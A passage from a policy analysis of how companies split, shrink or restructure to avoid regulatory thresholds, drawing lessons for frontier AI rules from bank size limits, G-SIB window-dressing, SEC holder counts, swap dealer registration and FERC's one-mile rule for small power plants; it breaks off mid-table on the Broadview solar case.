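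A court would have had to find that the companies had structured themselves in a way that "purposely and unreasonably" limited or avoided liability, and that this structure had frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages, or an order to change their conduct. A group that split up for tax reasons would not have met the first condition, and a developer with enough money to pay would not have met the second.

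Suppose Ironwood had no money left when its model caused serious harm. SB 1047 set the maximum penalty for a first violation of this kind at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, training with 2 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, so Ironwood could have owed $22.5 million. The state could have collected from Juniper if the same owner controlled both companies and had arranged them to avoid such penalties. If Juniper had separate owners, it wouldn't have been an affiliate, so the clause wouldn't have applied.

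The clause also dealt only with who pays, not which developers the bill covered. It didn't need to address coverage, because SB 1047 had no revenue test. A similar clause in a law with a revenue test would have to let the supervisor combine the companies' revenue before anyone broke the rules. New York's section on violations has neither kind of clause.

### New York's list of owners

Unlike California, New York will require large developers to disclose their owners. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must file a statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or did in the past five years. If either is publicly traded, the statement must list only owners of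 50% or more.

New York opened registration in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers must register by January 1, 2027. They must renew their registration statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or other details change materially. A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document.

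The list of past owners could help with spin-offs, because it would show that a newly independent laboratory had a large parent until recently. The 50% line for public companies is much less useful. Someone with 40% of the votes can often control one when thousands of small shareholders hold the rest, and the statement wouldn't have to include that person.

Only companies that already count as large developers have to file. If Ironwood and Juniper claimed to have separate owners, neither would submit a list, and New York would have nothing to check the claim against. The penalty clause applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a required statement, but the act doesn't define "large frontier model" and requires only large developers to file.

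Even if Ironwood did file, it would list its own shareholders, not Juniper's. The state could spot the ten funds only by comparing both companies' lists. The state would therefore need ownership statements from every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, and from any company with an exclusive license to sell a frontier model. The state's new AI office may be able to use its rulemaking power to ask frontier developers for this information. Whether the office could ask a company like Juniper, which has never trained a model, is less clear.

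## How financial regulators handled firms near a threshold

Banks and securities firms have adjusted themselves to numerical thresholds for decades. Some got below a threshold by taking less risk, which lawmakers would welcome. Others only looked smaller on the day the regulator measured them, or in the legal form it measured.

### Banks that stopped just short of $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, tied many new duties to a bank's total assets. At $10 billion, a bank had to run its own annual stress tests, came under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and lost part of the fee it earned when customers paid by debit card. At $50 billion, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, it faced closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, capital and liquidity requirements, stress tests, and a requirement to write a "living will"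 explaining how to wind the company up. Stricter capital and liquidity rules began at $250 billion.

The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* says asset thresholds are objective and transparent and leave little room for regulatory arbitrage. It also warns that a single cutoff can create a "cliff", where a few more dollars of assets bring a large new burden. Another report from the Service, *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017), points out that each bank is only slightly larger than the next, so there is no obvious cutoff above which a bank becomes important to the whole system.

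Banks responded to the Dodd–Frank Act's size thresholds. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) first used an event study, which infers investors' expectations from how share prices move on news. The results implied that banks above the thresholds faced higher net regulatory costs. They also found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher loan rates. A bank trying to stay below a threshold has little room to grow, so it has reason to save that room for its most profitable loans.

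*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* found that banks that crossed $10 billion tended to slow their growth on the approach, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then grow faster as they crossed, mainly by buying other banks. This makes sense if much of the new regulatory burden is a fixed cost. A compliance bill of $10 million a year (an invented figure) is 0.1% of assets for a $10 billion bank but 0.05% for a $20 billion one. A sharp threshold can therefore encourage mergers as well as hold banks back.

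### What bunching reveals about cost

To measure bunching, researchers estimate how many banks there would be in each size range without the threshold, then check whether the actual counts are higher just below it and lower just above. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) explains the reasoning with a $250 million threshold, above which banks faced a fuller review under the Community Reinvestment Act. Slowing its growth costs a bank money, so a bank that does this to stay below the threshold must expect the rules above it to cost more.

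Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, turn this reasoning into an estimate. In their model, a bank earns the difference between its lending rate and its deposit rate, and has to offer depositors more as it grows. Crossing a threshold costs it a fixed share of its profit. The model implies that a bank whose best size is x times the threshold loses this share of its profit by staying just below:

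1 − (1 + ln x) / x

A bank with productivity z and log assets q lends at rate R and pays a deposit rate of (q − z)/θ, where θ measures how readily deposits respond to that rate. Its profit is (1 + q₀ − q) × e^q / θ, where q₀ = z + θR − 1 is the most profitable size without regulation. The ratio of profit at the threshold to profit at q₀ is (1 + ln x)/x, where x is the bank's assets at q₀ divided by the threshold.

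| Size the bank would choose with no threshold | Profit lost by staying just below $10 billion |
|---|---|
| $10.5 billion | 0.1% |
| $11 billion | 0.4% |
| $12 billion | 1.5% |
| $15 billion | 6.3% |

If the rules cost a bank 1.5% of its profit, banks that would have had between $10 billion and $12 billion in assets stay below the $10 billion threshold, and larger ones pay. A researcher who saw that banks in this range were missing could work backwards to the 1.5%. At the $12 billion cutoff, C equals D in the earlier comparison of costs, since staying small is lawful. Real data are messier because banks differ and can't control their size exactly.

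Alvero and colleagues conclude that Dodd-Frank's costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. Banks that want relief from Congress have a reason to give high estimates, and so do AI developers.

It would be hard to check AI developers' estimates this way because only about a dozen companies train frontier models, while the United States has more than 4,000 banks. If 20 banks would be expected in a size range by chance, chance could not plausibly explain finding 60. But if one of the dozen AI developers would be expected just below a threshold by chance, three or more would turn up there about 8% of the time. Finding three would therefore prove little. A supervisor might do better by counting models, which are more numerous, but it would need each developer's own compute figures because outside estimates are too rough to show which models are just under a threshold.

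### Raising the line and adding steps

In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), the change also let the Fed apply those standards to companies with at least $100 billion in certain circumstances. Congress raised the threshold for required stress tests from $10 billion to $250 billion but left the threshold for debit-card and consumer-protection rules at $10 billion.

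In 2019 the Fed and two other agencies divided banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories.

| Category | Which banks it covers |
|---|---|
| I | Global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure |
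| IV | All the others |

The $75 billion tests cover a bank that is smaller but does riskier business, which a line based on assets alone would miss.

*The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, a Cleveland Fed commentary on the years 2016 to 2023, finds that the new framework, which added a few rules at each threshold instead of all of them at $50 billion, reduced bunching. The model above predicts a similar result. A rule that costs 4% of profit at a $10 billion threshold would hold back banks that would otherwise have grown to as much as $13.7 billion. If the rule cost only 1%, that upper limit would fall to $11.6 billion.

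Higher thresholds also leave more banks lightly supervised. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, and the bank failed in March 2023. The Fed's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the 2019 framework and a softer approach had hindered supervision. The framework used average assets over four quarters and then gave banks time to adapt, so the company would not have faced its first Fed stress test until 2024. Although the bank was well below the $250 billion threshold, regulators protected all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, because they feared that its failure would spread.

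The Fed nonetheless plans to raise its thresholds again. In October, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Fed planned to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply. The Fed is also drafting a proposal to adjust fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that some thresholds had not changed in four decades, and that unchanged thresholds burden small banks more as prices rise and the economy grows.

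A bank that stayed under $50 billion in assets partly served the law's purpose, because the failure of a smaller bank does less damage, but its borrowers faced slower lending and higher rates. The $10 billion line is harder to defend, since customers need protection from unfair treatment whether their bank has $9.9 billion or $10.1 billion.

Training compute is a less reliable measure of an AI developer than assets are of a bank. A bank with $60 billion in loans has at least $60 billion in assets for the Fed to count, but a developer with better methods can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Regularly raising a compute threshold would also be risky. Inflation makes a $10 billion bank less important each year, whereas better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same 10^26 FLOP.

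### Banks that shrank for New Year's Eve

Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks on 13 indicators, such as derivatives and lending between banks. The score places each G-SIB in a bucket with a fixed extra capital requirement. Moving up a bucket raises the requirement by 0.5% to 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, or $5 billion to $10 billion for a bank with $1 trillion in such assets.

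Most of the indicators come from the bank's balance sheet on the last day of the year, so a bank can lower its score by doing less business for a few weeks. Regulators call this window-dressing. Suppose a bank holds 6% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives, a category that makes up 6.67% of the score. These derivatives add 6% × 6.67% × 10,000, or 40 points, to its score. If the bank cuts them by a fifth at the end of December, its score falls by 8 points. In the American version of the system, each bucket is 100 points wide, so this drop moves a bank into a lower bucket only if its score was just above the boundary.

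Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, compared 15 banks that were usually no more than 40 points below a bucket's threshold with 55 that were above one or far from one. The data ran from 2010 to 2022 and covered 97% of global activity in these derivatives. Before the capital requirement took effect in 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end, compared with the quarters before and after. Afterwards the 55 kept making cuts of about that size, but the average cut among the 15 rose to over 20% in 2019 and was still nearly 15% in 2021.

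After controlling for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues attribute 8 percentage points of the year-end cut in derivatives to the G-SIB rules, about half of the total. The 15 banks held derivatives with a face value of €351 trillion, so this comes to roughly €30 trillion a year. The evidence for repos, which are short-term secured loans, is weaker. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022) also found larger cuts at banks that had more to gain and at those that could easily adjust their balance sheets.

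The Global Financial Markets Association, the Institute of International Finance and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association told the Basel Committee that they did not believe its proposal rested on robust evidence of window-dressing. Activity also falls at year-end for other reasons, including holidays, but those reasons don't explain why only the banks just below a threshold changed their behavior after 2016.

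Window-dressing defeats the rule's purpose because the bank holds less capital despite being just as risky for the other eleven months. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that the practice lowered capital requirements for up to 13 EU banks between 2014 and 2020 and let three avoid G-SIB status altogether. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, warn that it can also harm everyone else, because a drop in activity at certain dates can worsen any shock that arrives at the same time.

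Banks just above the threshold for a higher bucket cut their activity much less than banks just below it. Naylor and colleagues suggest that the banks above may have expected supervisors to use their discretion to put them back in the higher bucket. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, that discretion discouraged avoidance without supervisors having to use it.

### Averaging over the year

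A regulator can make window-dressing less useful by measuring more often. Suppose a bank cuts its derivatives by 20% for the last ten of the year's 250 business days.

| What the regulator measures | Fall in the reported figure |
|---|---|
| The last day of the year | 20% |
| The average of four quarter-ends | 5% |
| The average of twelve month-ends | 1.7% |
| The average of every business day | 0.8% |

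A bank could still lower its figure by the full 20% under quarterly averaging if it made the cut four times a year, but it would lose four times as much business. Under daily averaging, four such cuts would lower the figure by only 3.2%.

Another banking rule, the leverage ratio, gives some evidence that averaging discourages firms from shrinking temporarily at reporting dates. The ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposure. EU banks could calculate it from quarter-end figures, while some other jurisdictions required daily averages. According to research that Naylor and colleagues review, EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks in those jurisdictions did.

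The Basel Committee consulted on averaging for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) in March 2024. It asked about using month-end, quarter-end or daily figures and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. The Federal Reserve made its own proposal in 2023, dropped it, and issued a new one in March 2026. As of December 1, Bowman expected the Fed to finish the G-SIB rule "shortly" but gave no date, EconoTimes reports.

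Under the 2026 proposal, American global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) would report daily averages for items they can easily trade, such as derivatives, and monthly averages for items that are harder to move or value. The Fed chose monthly averages where it thought the costs of daily ones would outweigh the benefits. The proposal would also narrow the score bands used to set most of the extra capital these banks must hold, so a bank would gain less by lowering its score just enough to drop into the band below.

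Under the Fed's proposal, large banks that are not yet global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) would use the average of their figures at four quarter-ends. The Fed reasons that these banks generally have less incentive to manage their figures. That seems right for most of them, but a bank just below the G-SIB threshold has as much to gain from doing so as any other bank, and the proposal would measure it less often than G-SIBs.

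Averaging would do little for a training-compute threshold, because compute is a running total that a developer can't temporarily lower at year-end. Averaging suits quantities that go up and down, such as monthly users or the number of chips a developer controls. It also delays coverage of fast-growing firms, as does the twelve-month user count in Ball's draft statute, and AI developers often grow much faster than banks.

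### Facebook's 500th shareholder

The Securities Exchange Act requires a company to register with the SEC and publish financial reports once its shares are widely held. In 2011, the threshold under section 12(g) of the act was 500 "holders of record" for companies with more than $10 million in assets. A holder of record is anyone listed as an owner in the company's books. If 400 people own shares directly and a fund owns shares on behalf of 1,000 clients, the company has 401 holders of record.

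In January 2011 Goldman Sachs invested $450 million in Facebook, which was still private, and planned to sell up to $1.5 billion more of Facebook's shares to wealthy clients through a special vehicle. The vehicle would have counted as one holder toward the registration threshold. But under an existing SEC rule, 12g5-1(b)(3), a company must count the people behind a form of holding if it knows or has reason to know that the form is "used primarily to circumvent" the registration requirement.

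The word "primarily" would have made the rule hard to apply, because Goldman could have given reasons for the vehicle that would have held even without the 500-holder threshold. It could have argued that the vehicle pooled investments too small for Facebook to handle one by one, and that its clients wanted access to a company they could not otherwise buy into.

After the plan became public, Goldman withdrew the offer to American clients, saying that the media attention might conflict with the rules on private sales, which barred general advertising. It sold $1 billion of shares to clients abroad. Facebook announced that it had expected to pass 500 holders in 2011 anyway and would start publishing accounts by April 30, 2012. Facebook sold shares to the public that May. The SEC never announced a decision on whether the vehicle broke its 500-holder rule.

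Congress had meanwhile raised the threshold. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act, signed in April 2012, set it at 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not "accredited investors", a category based mainly on wealth and income. The act also excluded from the count employees who received shares as pay. It required the SEC to study whether the agency needed new powers to enforce the anti-circumvention rule. In October 2012, SEC staff reported that the existing powers were adequate.

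Goldman's vehicle would have defeated the purpose of section 12(g), since over a thousand people might have had money in Facebook without seeing its accounts, and it did not reduce anyone's risk. Raising the threshold made such vehicles less necessary by requiring less disclosure, partly on the theory that wealthy investors can look after themselves. Unlike investors, people harmed by an AI model have usually not chosen to take the risk.

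Counting the people behind a single account would help with AI user thresholds, where one business customer may serve a million people. This kind of look-through rule is less useful for compute thresholds, because it works when the hidden quantity is already recorded, as the fund's clients are, and there may be no reliable record linking a student model to its teacher. A company that crossed the threshold also had 120 days after the end of its financial year to register. Investors could read the accounts late without much harm, but under the same deadline a dangerous model would have been on the market for months by the time its developer had to register.

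### Swap dealers and the missing guarantees

Dodd-Frank also brought swaps under regulation. In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a floating one. Firms that deal in swaps must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), but small dealers are exempt. The CFTC and SEC first proposed exempting firms with up to $100 million of dealing over 12 months, measured by face value. After industry objections, they set the limit at $3 billion in 2012, with a temporary limit of $8 billion during a transition. In 2018 the CFTC made the $8 billion limit permanent. It found that registered dealers were already involved in nearly all swaps, so lowering the limit to $3 billion would have added little coverage.

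The CFTC makes each company count the swap dealing of others under common control, to stop a group from staying below the registration threshold by dividing its dealing among subsidiaries. But a company can leave out any affiliate that has already registered. Suppose a group has three companies that deal in $5 billion, $5 billion and $2 billion of swaps. Their $12 billion total is above the $8 billion threshold, so none of them is exempt. If one of the $5 billion companies registers, the other two are left with $7 billion and can stay unregistered. This is reasonable if the aim is to supervise most of the market, but less so if the unregistered part is the dangerous part.

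Foreign subsidiaries caused regulators more trouble. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, a foreign company's swaps with other foreigners largely escaped American rules unless an American parent guaranteed them. Large American banks then began removing the guarantees from their foreign subsidiaries. Often the bankers and the subsidiaries stayed where they were and only the contract changed. The law professor Michael Greenberger, a former CFTC official, argued in a 2018 paper that the banks had used a footnote in the guidance to escape Dodd-Frank's swap rules at will.

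The banks had a partial defense, since the guarantee was the reason for the rule. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue in 2008 largely because it had guaranteed the swaps sold by its London-based unit. Without a guarantee, a foreign unit's customers have no legal claim on the parent, so if the unit fails, less of the loss should reach the United States. But a parent may pay anyway to protect its reputation. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from its struggling investment vehicles onto its own books, though it had no legal duty to.

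The CFTC then looked for a test that the banks could not avoid by rewriting a contract. In 2016 its rules on margin (the collateral that the parties to a swap must post) began to cover any foreign swap dealer whose results an American parent included in its consolidated accounts, with or without a guarantee. A company can't easily drop a subsidiary from its accounts while keeping control of it. The CFTC also proposed using this test to decide who had to register, but never adopted that proposal.

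The CFTC's final cross-border rule, in 2020, created a narrower class of "significant risk subsidiaries", which had to count all their dealing toward the registration threshold. A subsidiary could fall into this class only if it had an American parent with at least $50 billion in assets. The rule also exempted subsidiaries that the Federal Reserve already supervised as part of a bank group, which excluded many of those whose parents had removed their guarantees. The margin rule was therefore the broadest remedy, and removing the guarantees still let the banks avoid much of the other regulation.

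Removing the guarantee on a swap at least changes who pays if the swap loses money. Moving an AI model to a foreign affiliate doesn't affect what the model can do, and users in the United States may still be able to reach it over the internet. Swap losses also fall on known parties, while the victims of a cyberattack have no contract with the developer that could limit who is harmed.

### Naming a firm directly

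These rules all depend on a number, but Dodd-Frank also lets regulators cover a firm without using one. Under section 113, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. This requires a two-thirds vote, including the Secretary's. The Council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife in 2013 and 2014.

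GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric (GE), responded by shrinking. In April 2015 GE announced that it would sell most of the business. By the time the Council lifted the designation in June 2016, GE Capital had shed more than half its assets, relied much less on short-term borrowing and no longer owned an American bank. GE had commercial reasons for the sales as well, but the firm still escaped the designation by becoming less dangerous, which was the purpose of the law. Much of what it sold went to other lenders, some of which bank regulators already supervised.

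Shrinking an AI developer reduces risk less reliably than shrinking a bank does. If the developer dismisses most of its staff and sells its data centers, its trained models still exist, and a buyer can run them without any loss of capability. A developer also keeps its model after selling a copy, whereas a bank no longer holds a loan it has sold.

MetLife instead challenged its designation in court, and in March 2016 a federal judge in Washington threw it out. She found that the Council had departed from its own guidance without explanation, by not assessing how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress, and had ignored what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but withdrew in January 2018, and by that October the Council had released Prudential, the last of the four firms, from designation. In 2019 the Council adopted guidance that made designation harder,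 including a cost-benefit test, and in 2023 it reversed much of that guidance.

The ruling released MetLife from designation without requiring it to change its business, so the ruling itself did not reduce risk. Whether it defeated the law's purpose depends on whether MetLife was ever a threat, which the court did not decide. The case also shows that designation can take longer than most AI models stay at the frontier. The Council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under consideration and took 17 months to reach a final vote. The court took another 15 months to overturn the designation.

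Under Section 113(c), the Council can put a company's financial activities under Fed supervision if it finds both that they would threaten financial stability and that the company "is organized or operates in such a manner as to evade" this part of the law. The clause therefore doesn't cover a harmless firm that reorganizes to save on compliance. The Council has never announced a decision under it. Perhaps the threat of its use deterred evasion, or perhaps the Council didn't need it, since it can use its ordinary power to designate firms without proving that anyone meant to evade.

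### Banks that could not simply leave

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies in September 2008, during the financial crisis, which gave them easier access to emergency loans from the Fed. Congress worried that firms like these would take public help and then give up their banks to escape the stricter rules. Section 117 of Dodd-Frank, nicknamed the "Hotel California" provision, closes off that escape. It covers any company that was a bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets on January 1, 2010, and that had received money from the government's bank rescue program. If such a company stops being a bank holding company, the Fed supervises it as though the Financial Stability Oversight Council had designated it.

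A firm can ask the Council to release it from section 117, as Zions, a Utah-based bank with about $66 billion in assets, did in 2018. Zions merged its holding company into its bank, which left no holding company for the Fed to supervise. The Council granted the request that September, finding no significant likelihood that Zions could threaten financial stability.

Zions openly used the merger to remove a second regulator. The merger did little to reduce the bank's risk, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency continued to supervise the bank, which already held nearly all of Zions's assets. The strictest rules would no longer have applied to Zions in any case, because Congress had raised the main threshold to $250 billion a few months earlier.

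Section 117 puts the burden of proof on the company. Zions had to show that it was harmless before the rules stopped applying to it, whereas the Council had to build a case against MetLife before applying them. But the section covers a closed list of companies, so a bank that grew past $50 billion in 2011, or one that never took rescue money, can leave without asking. A rule for AI developers that kept a firm covered because of its past would also have to cover any company that acquired its model. When Zions lost its holding company, its loans stayed in the bank, where its regulator could still supervise them. A developer could sell its model to a company that has never been covered and then surrender its frontier status, and continued supervision of the seller would miss the firm that now has the model.

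## How energy regulators handled split and undersized projects

A wind farm is much easier to divide than a bank because each turbine makes electricity on its own. A developer can put half the turbines in one company and half in another without losing any output. American regulators have spent more than forty years deciding when to treat the halves as one project, mostly under a law that favors small power plants.

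### The 80-megawatt limit and the one-mile rule

Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA) in 1978 to encourage alternatives to fossil fuels. The act requires electric utilities to buy power from "qualifying facilities" at a price based on what the utilities would otherwise have paid to generate or buy it. These facilities are also exempt from some state and federal regulation. A wind or solar plant qualifies only if it and any other facilities at the same site have a combined capacity of no more than 80 megawatts. Congress left it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to decide what "the same site" means.

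According to the Ninth Circuit's *SEIA v. FERC*, a 2023 federal appeals ruling, FERC decided in 1980 that two plants shared a site if they had the same owner, used the same energy resource and were within one mile of each other. Plants more than a mile apart counted as separate. FERC admitted at the time that the one-mile limit was "essentially arbitrary".

The rule gave developers an obvious way to divide a large project. A single 150-megawatt wind farm received no benefits under PURPA, but if its developer left a gap of just over a mile in the middle, the utility had to buy the output of both 75-megawatt halves.

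The best-known dispute concerned Pioneer Wind Park I and II, two Wyoming projects that Wasatch Wind certified separately. They connected to the same substation, and some of their power lines ran within a mile of each other, but every turbine in one was more than a mile from every turbine in the other. A local group, the Northern Laramie Range Alliance, asked FERC to treat them as one project and revoke their status. Opponents also argued that Wasatch had not certified the projects in good faith.

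FERC refused in March 2012 and again that June. Stoel Rives, the law firm that represented the developer, explains the reasoning in *FERC Confirms That Its "One-Mile" Rule is a Safe Harbor*. FERC measured the mile between pieces of generating equipment, so shared lines and substations didn't matter. The rule was also a safe harbor, which meant a developer that kept the distance could rely on it whatever its motives. FERC reasoned that Congress wanted to encourage small plants, and that letting opponents argue over each one would discourage them. The Alliance went to court, but according to Midpage's *Northern Laramie Range Alliance v. FERC*, the Tenth Circuit dismissed the case without ruling on the one-mile rule because the group lacked standing to sue.

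A developer whose plants were less than a mile apart could ask FERC for a waiver. In 1980 FERC granted one for three clusters of turbines because the land and wind at each were distinct. In another case it refused a waiver for a new generator 600 to 700 feet from an existing one. Opponents had no equivalent way to argue that plants more than a mile apart were really one plant, so the exceptions could only help developers.

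How to measure the distance between projects was also open to dispute. Greentech Media's *How Calculating FERC's 1-Mile Rule Could Affect Renewable Energy Projects* describes four adjoining wind projects in Montana, called Beaver Creek, of about 80 megawatts each. One proposal was to measure the distance between them from each project's "weighted geographic center". By that method, two wind farms three miles across could share a boundary and still count as three miles apart. The utility NorthWestern asked FERC for a ruling, but FERC dismissed the request without one in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Petition for Declaratory Order as Moot* (2019).

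### Order 872

FERC changed the rule in 2020 with Order 872 (Federal Register, 2020), which records complaints from utilities, state officials and others that developers were deliberately placing plants slightly more than a mile apart. Several solar groups replied that there was no evidence of this. The developer sPower asked how anyone who complied with a clear rule could be circumventing it.

FERC conceded that splitting projects "may not be an everyday occurrence" but thought it likely enough to justify a change. It cited particular projects but didn't estimate how many there were. Many of the complaints came from utilities, which had their own reasons to want to buy less power from small plants. The evidence therefore shows that some developers split projects, but not that the practice was widespread. In its follow-up order, published in the Federal Register as *Qualifying Facility Rates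 and Requirements* (2020), FERC wrote that Congress had not meant the benefits for large plants that "masquerade as small power production".

The new rule, which the eCFR's *Criteria for qualifying small power production facilities* still listed in August 2026, has three distance bands. Plants with the same owner and energy resource are at one site if they are a mile or less apart, and at separate sites if they are 10 miles or more apart. Between those distances, FERC presumes that they are at separate sites, but an opponent can try to rebut this. FERC measures from the edge of the nearest turbine, solar panel or inverter of each plant, having rejected the idea of measuring from the plant's geographic center.

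For plants in the middle band, FERC decides case by case, weighing physical and business factors, none of which is decisive on its own. The physical factors include shared land, permits, control systems, transformers and grid connections. The business factors include whether the plants have the same operator, lender or customer, and whether one company built both within 12 months.

Solar developers objected that several of these factors prove little. North Carolina's Department of Justice told FERC that a handful of firms operated and maintained nearly half of the country's solar plants, so two unrelated projects could easily share a contractor. Developers also build near existing substations because connecting there is cheaper. FERC kept the factors anyway. A supervisor deciding whether two AI developers were really one would have the same problem, since many unrelated laboratories rent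 computers from the same few cloud companies. Shared training code or staff would be better evidence.

FERC treats two plants as separate if their owners are unrelated, even if the plants stand side by side. NorthWestern warned that developers arranged their ownership to stay just outside the legal definition of an affiliate, which generally starts at 10% of a company's voting shares. It gave the example of a plant that held 5% of another and shared its power lines. FERC can also treat two companies as affiliates if they are unlikely to bargain at arm's length, and it said when it proposed the rule that it would consider doing so. Neither California's SB 53 nor the federal FRONTIER Act gives a supervisor a similar power over AI companies.

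Order 872 also made it cheaper to challenge a plant's status. Opponents previously had to file a separate petition, and the fee had reached $30,000. They can now protest without a fee when a plant first certifies itself, but they must support the protest with specific facts and documents. The plant keeps its status while FERC considers the case, which normally takes up to 90 days.

### Two 60-megawatt wind farms

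Suppose one company owns two 60-megawatt wind farms. Their combined 120 megawatts is over the limit, so their status depends on whether they share a site.

| Distance apart | 1980 rule | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 miles | One site, over the limit | One site, over the limit |
| 4 miles | Separate sites, both qualify | Both qualify unless an opponent proves that they share a site |
| 12 miles | Separate sites, both qualify | Separate sites, both qualify |

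An opponent would have a strong case for treating two farms 4 miles apart as one project if they shared a substation, a control room and a building permit, and the same contractor had finished both in one summer. The case would be weak if the farms had separate grid connections and sold to different utilities.

Under the old rule, a company with farms 0.8 miles apart could have made both qualify by moving the nearest turbines a little over a fifth of a mile. The same move now creates only a presumption that the farms are separate, which an opponent can challenge. To be certain that both qualify, the company has to put 10 miles between them, and sharing a substation over that distance costs a good deal more. In terms of the earlier cost comparison, FERC raised p, the chance that a split fails, above zero for farms between 1 and 10 miles apart, and raised D, the cost of a split that is certain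 to work.

The company could still avoid having the farms counted together by building one wind farm and one solar farm, which would be separate at any distance because they use different energy resources. It could also sell one of the farms to an unrelated buyer.

Developers complained that the change enlarged the area in which a second plant was risky from about 3 square miles to over 300, because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. FERC correctly answered that the presumption in most of that area still favors the developer. But the complaint was partly about lenders, who dislike even a modest chance that a plant will lose its status.

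### Plants built under the old rule

Owners who had relied on the one-mile rule asked FERC to exempt existing plants permanently. FERC exempted each plant only until it underwent a "substantive" change, such as a change in capacity of at least one megawatt or 5%, or a change in ownership of at least 10%. FERC reasoned that a plant changed in this way was no longer the same plant.

Critics replied that this would make plants hard to sell and leave owners stuck with old equipment, because an upgrade could expose them to a challenge. New England's small hydroelectric companies pointed out that many power contracts require a plant to keep its qualifying status, so an owner might lose its contract and default on its loans after a minor change of ownership. FERC thought these fears were overstated, because the only plants at risk were those with nearby affiliates and a combined capacity of more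 than 80 megawatts.

A similar exemption would work less well for AI developers. An unchanged wind farm does not become more dangerous over time, but a developer can give an old model new tools or more time to reason, which could make it more dangerous and might not count as a change to the model.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The Solar Energy Industries Association and several environmental groups challenged Order 872 in court. They argued that "site" means a physical place, so FERC couldn't consider contracts or financing. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in September 2023. The court observed that people would not normally call a zoo and a reservoir a mile apart one site, but they might if both were in Central Park. The 1980 rule had already taken ownership into account.

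The challengers also called the 10-mile figure arbitrary, since FERC could as easily have chosen five or seventeen. The court accepted that other figures would have worked, but held that an agency may pick any reasonable number from a range, just as a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is lawful even if 50 would do. FERC had also considered the interests of owners who relied on the old rule and taken some steps to protect them. However, the court found that FERC should have prepared an environmental assessment before changing its rules. It left the rules in force while FERC addressed the error, because striking them down would have been very disruptive.

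The court relied partly on *Chevron*, a doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, but this part of the ruling still looks fairly safe, because Congress had expressly told FERC to determine what a site was, and the panel's third judge would have upheld the rule without *Chevron*. An AI supervisor would have a weaker claim to close a gap on its own if its statute left "affiliate" or "training run" undefined and didn't direct the supervisor to define it.

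### Broadview and the meaning of 80 megawatts

A developer can also argue about a plant's size without splitting it. Broadview, a solar project in Montana, has panels that can produce 160 megawatts and a battery that can release 50. Both supply direct current, so all their power has to pass through inverters that convert it to the alternating current the grid uses. The inverters can deliver only 80 megawatts.

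In *Solar Energy Industries Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit had to decide what the act means by "power production capacity". The judges and parties offered three interpretations.

| What counts | Broadview's capacity | Who took this view |
|---|---|---|
| The solar panels | 160 megawatts | The utilities, and FERC in September 2020 |
| Power sent to the grid, plus power sent to the battery | 130 megawatts | The dissenting judge |
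| The most power the plant can send to the grid at one time | 80 megawatts | FERC from March 2021, and the court's majority |

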